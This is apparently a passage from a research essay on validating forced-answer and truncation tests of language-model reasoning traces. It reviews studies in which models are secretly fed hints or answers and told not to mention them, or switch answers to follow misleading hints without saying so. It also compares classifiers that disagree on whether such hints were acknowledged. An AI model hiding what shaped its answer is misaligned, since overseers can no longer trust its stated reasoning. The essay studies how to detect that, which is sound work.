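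Probes also need testing on material unlike their training data. Ivanova and colleagues argue that any method for analysing traces should pass this test, because a method can otherwise succeed by learning an accidental pattern. For example, long traces are more likely to be near their end, so a probe could use length alone to predict when a model will stop reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the two kinds of example within each 500-token band of length.

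Ivanova and colleagues trained probes on varied non-mathematical tasks, then tested them on maths puzzles. The probes ranked Qwen3-32B traces well by how likely they were to end within the next 100 tokens, with AUCs above 0.90. GPT-5.2, which read the traces without access to activations, did worse than chance. It predicted that the end was near at least 93% of the time, but this was true in only half of the cases. Ivanova and colleagues caution that a better prompt or model might improve this result. Even so, a researcher who uses a language model to judge where a trace is heading should check it for this kind of bias.

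### Cases with nothing to find and cases with a known answer

The prefill experiments on secret-keeping models had no reported negative control. A researcher could create one for a forced answer by removing a necessary fact from the question, such as the coat's original price, and checking whether the model still confidently picks a letter.

Another control is to ask the question with no reasoning trace. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, recommends this for studies that corrupt reasoning steps, because a model that can answer from the question alone may not need the steps. But this control can't show that a forced answer was manufactured, because a model that answers B without reasoning may have known B from the start. Measuring how often forcing produces a made-up answer requires questions whose answers the model can't know.

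In a planted case, the researcher knows what information the model should have and when. A simple design could withhold a fact until a fixed point in the trace. For example, the model might have to look up the size of the price rise with a tool and receive "10%" only at step 20. Before that step, a forced answer about the final price cannot be a revealed one. After it, the researcher can see how soon forced answers become correct, then change the figure to 20% and check that the answers change to match. One set of traces would provide both the negative control and the planted case.

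Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used planted cases to test early answering and six other measures. They made two versions of a model that gave the same answer for different reasons. In one version, Rihanna might be a researcher and in the other a lawyer, so both should answer "no" when asked if she is a singer. An explanation that mentions research is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, but all seven often did no better than chance.

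*CASE* (2026) nevertheless adopted early answering as one of its main measures, citing Zaman and Srivastava for the view that it is among the most reliable. It could be among the most reliable and still be weak, if the other measures are weak too. Zaman and Srivastava's test was also somewhat artificial. In their main experiments, they changed the model's "knowledge" through its prompt and used synthetic explanations, so early answering truncated text the model hadn't written. It might do better on the model's own reasoning.

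In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) induced unfaithfulness in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one condition, they gave the model the answer it had originally reached, added that an expert thought it was correct, and told the model it could use this information but not mention it. In a second condition, they secretly supplied an outline of the solution. Their score estimates how much of the answer's dependence on earlier steps comes from steps that don't logically support it.

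| Question set | Answer score: no hint | Answer score: secret answer | Whole-trace score: no hint | Whole-trace score: secret outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.14% | 5.01% | 17.65% | 18.92% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 2.93% | 6.21% | 19.69% | 20.51% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 5.45% | 7.73% | 25.97% | 32.84% |

The secret answer raised the score for the final answer but not for the whole trace, and the secret outline raised the score for the whole trace. This is good evidence that the measure responds to hidden help and roughly shows where it entered, but much weaker evidence that it can identify a single unfaithful trace. The answer score on MATH with a secret answer (5.01%) is lower than the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA with no hint (5.45%), so a researcher would need a baseline from the same kind of question.

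It is also unclear how much the model used a hint that only confirmed its own answer. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this with a third condition. They told the model that an expert thought its answer was wrong, and looked at cases where it then changed the answer. Both scores rose. The method still depends on another language model to work out which steps support which.

### Later behaviour and the response to the demand

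A forced answer should help predict what the model does when nobody demands one. Suppose an agent is comparing suppliers and, when forced to answer 30% of the way through its trace, names the second supplier. The researcher should return to the same point, remove both the demand and the forced answer, and see where the agent places its order. If the forced answer stays in the conversation, the agent may order from the second supplier only to be consistent with it.

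Psychologists make a similar comparison between what people report about themselves and how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models' questionnaire scores with ratings of 2,500 of their responses to other prompts, and the two didn't match well. A personality questionnaire is very different from a forced answer to a sum, but both make a model commit to something it might not act on.

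The last test in the table is how the model responds to the demand itself. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people take a test, because a low maths score means something different if most of the errors come from misreading the questions. For a forced stop, the researcher should read and count everything the model writes before its answer.

A researcher can check whether the model treats inserted text as foreign by asking it in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect the forced answer. Asking the same question about unaltered text shows how often the model wrongly labels text as foreign. Even if the model denies that the inserted text is foreign, it may still have treated it that way, because models can react to inserted text without reporting it.

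### When two instruments share a bias

Two measures can agree because they make the same mistake. Young (2026) gives a clear example in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. Young took 10,276 traces in which 12 open-weight models had changed their answer to match a misleading hint. Three automatic classifiers then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint. The first searched for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed traces without a match to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

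| Classifier | All hints | Hints that someone favours an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Phrase search, then panel | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% |

On hints that someone favours an answer, the first two classifiers differ by only half a percentage point, while Claude's figure is 43 points lower. The second classifier automatically accepts everything the first one finds, including any mistakes, so the agreement between those two is not independent confirmation.

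Much of this gap comes from what the classifiers count as acknowledgement. A model might mention that a professor suggested B, then work through the chemistry and arrive at B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledging the hint, but Claude tends not to, because the trace presents the chemistry as the reason. Young had no human labels to compare with and doesn't claim that any classifier is right. But the choice of classifier can greatly change how a model ranks, as with Qwen3.5-27B, which was the most faithful of the 12 models according to the second classifier and seventh according to Claude.

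Forced answers have the same problem whenever another program has to interpret the result, for example to decide whether a model has changed its plan. They can also share a bias with other tests of the model itself. If the trace already contains "The answer is C", the model may copy C however the demand for an answer is worded, and it may also copy C in some free continuations.

Garcia found that corrupting the last third of worked maths solutions lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when that line was removed. Models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always failed when correct working ended with a wrong answer, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. The solutions came from the benchmark, and models may use their own reasoning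 differently. Researchers should still check whether the answer appears before the point where they truncate the reasoning.

Even agreement between internal measurements can be weak evidence about causes. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. When the overlap was above the median, the fall was also above the median 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the shared features did matter, but the degree of overlap barely predicted how much.

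It is best to combine tests that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as resampling and a probe. A negative control also helps, because it can show that a method produces made-up answers, though not whether a particular answer is made up.

Some disagreements will have no obvious explanation. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two tests fail to agree as expected, either test could be at fault, or the idea behind them could be. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* lists unclear distinctions between trait and method among the obstacles psychologists still face in using Campbell and Fiske's approach. A language model's habit of choosing the last number mentioned, for example, could count as a flaw in the forced-answer method or as part of how the model reasons.

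### A worked verdict

Suppose we ask a model, "In how many ways can five people sit around a round table if two of them refuse to sit together?" The options are (A) 6, (B) 12, (C) 24 and (D) 72. The correct answer is B, because the two people sit together in 12 of the 24 possible arrangements.

In an example with invented numbers, a model writes a 40-sentence trace and a researcher cuts it after sentence 12. By then the model has worked out the total of 24, but it hasn't mentioned the number 12 or counted the arrangements to exclude. The researcher closes the thinking block and adds "The best answer is (", and the model gives B a probability of 88%.

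The researcher first tries ten other demands, each with the options in a new order. The model chooses 12 in eight of them and 24 in the other two. The average probability of 12 is 74%, but it ranges from 35% to 93%. So the model isn't just choosing the letter B, though the wording clearly affects its confidence.

Next, the researcher runs 100 free continuations from sentence 12, and 71 of them give 12 as the final answer. The 95% interval is about 61% to 79%, so the original 88% was too high, but the average across the ten demands was about right.

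A probe trained on the endings of uninterrupted traces from other subjects gives 12 a probability of 63% at the same point, before any demand for an answer. On new subjects, the probe's top choice matches the model's most common ending 68% of the time. A second probe predicts that the next number the model mentions will be 24, so the first probably isn't just predicting the next word.

For the negative control, the researcher removes the number of people from the question and has the model write 50 new traces. The researcher cuts each trace after sentence 12 and uses the original stem, with the options shuffled. The model chooses the answer 12 in 19 of the 50 traces (38%), compared with 25% for random guessing.

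This limits how much the forced answer can show by itself. Suppose the researcher had thought it equally likely that the model was already leaning towards 12 and that it had no leaning at all. Suppose also that a model with that leaning would always choose 12 when forced. After seeing the forced answer, the probability that the model was leaning towards 12 would be

1 ÷ (1 + 0.38) = 72%

If a model with that leaning sometimes chose another option, the probability would be lower. The ten rewordings aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because they could all trigger the same guess. The continuations and the probe add more evidence.

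Cronbach and Meehl advise researchers to state how valid a test is, and not just declare it valid. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow their advice to put a number on it. A fair verdict here would be:

*After 12 sentences, the model was more likely to end at 12 than at any other option, with a probability of about 70%. Its activations probably already contained some information pointing to 12. The forced answer identified the right option but overstated the model's tendency to reach it. These tests do not show whether the model had worked out 12 before it had to answer, or whether it held a stable belief about the answer.*

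Saying "the model already knew the answer was 12" would be too strong. The probe could be detecting the 24 and the seating restriction, which together make 12 likely even if the model hasn't calculated it. The researcher also hasn't tried a planted case, tested later behaviour or checked whether the model treated the stem as foreign. If only 30 of the 100 continuations had ended in 12, the researcher would have to drop the claim about the model's final answer, although 12 could still have been its working answer.

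### What a paper should report

Some of the necessary standards already exist. Bean and colleagues recommend the first two items below, Young the third and Garcia the fourth:

- A precise definition of what the test is meant to measure.
- The sample size, the uncertainty in the main results and the effect of the required answer format.
- The full method for classifying free text, including any prompts, with a range of results from at least two classifiers.
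- The model's accuracy with no reasoning trace, and where in the trace the answer appears.

The remaining items are proposals specific to truncation, forced answers and prefills:

- The exact inserted text, how the researchers chose it, and the results for every wording they tried.
- The forced and natural answer distributions from the same cuts, including cuts where the model could go either way.
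- How often the method gives a confident answer when there is nothing to find.
- How much the model wrote between the cut and its answer.
- Which of the seven tests the researchers did not run.
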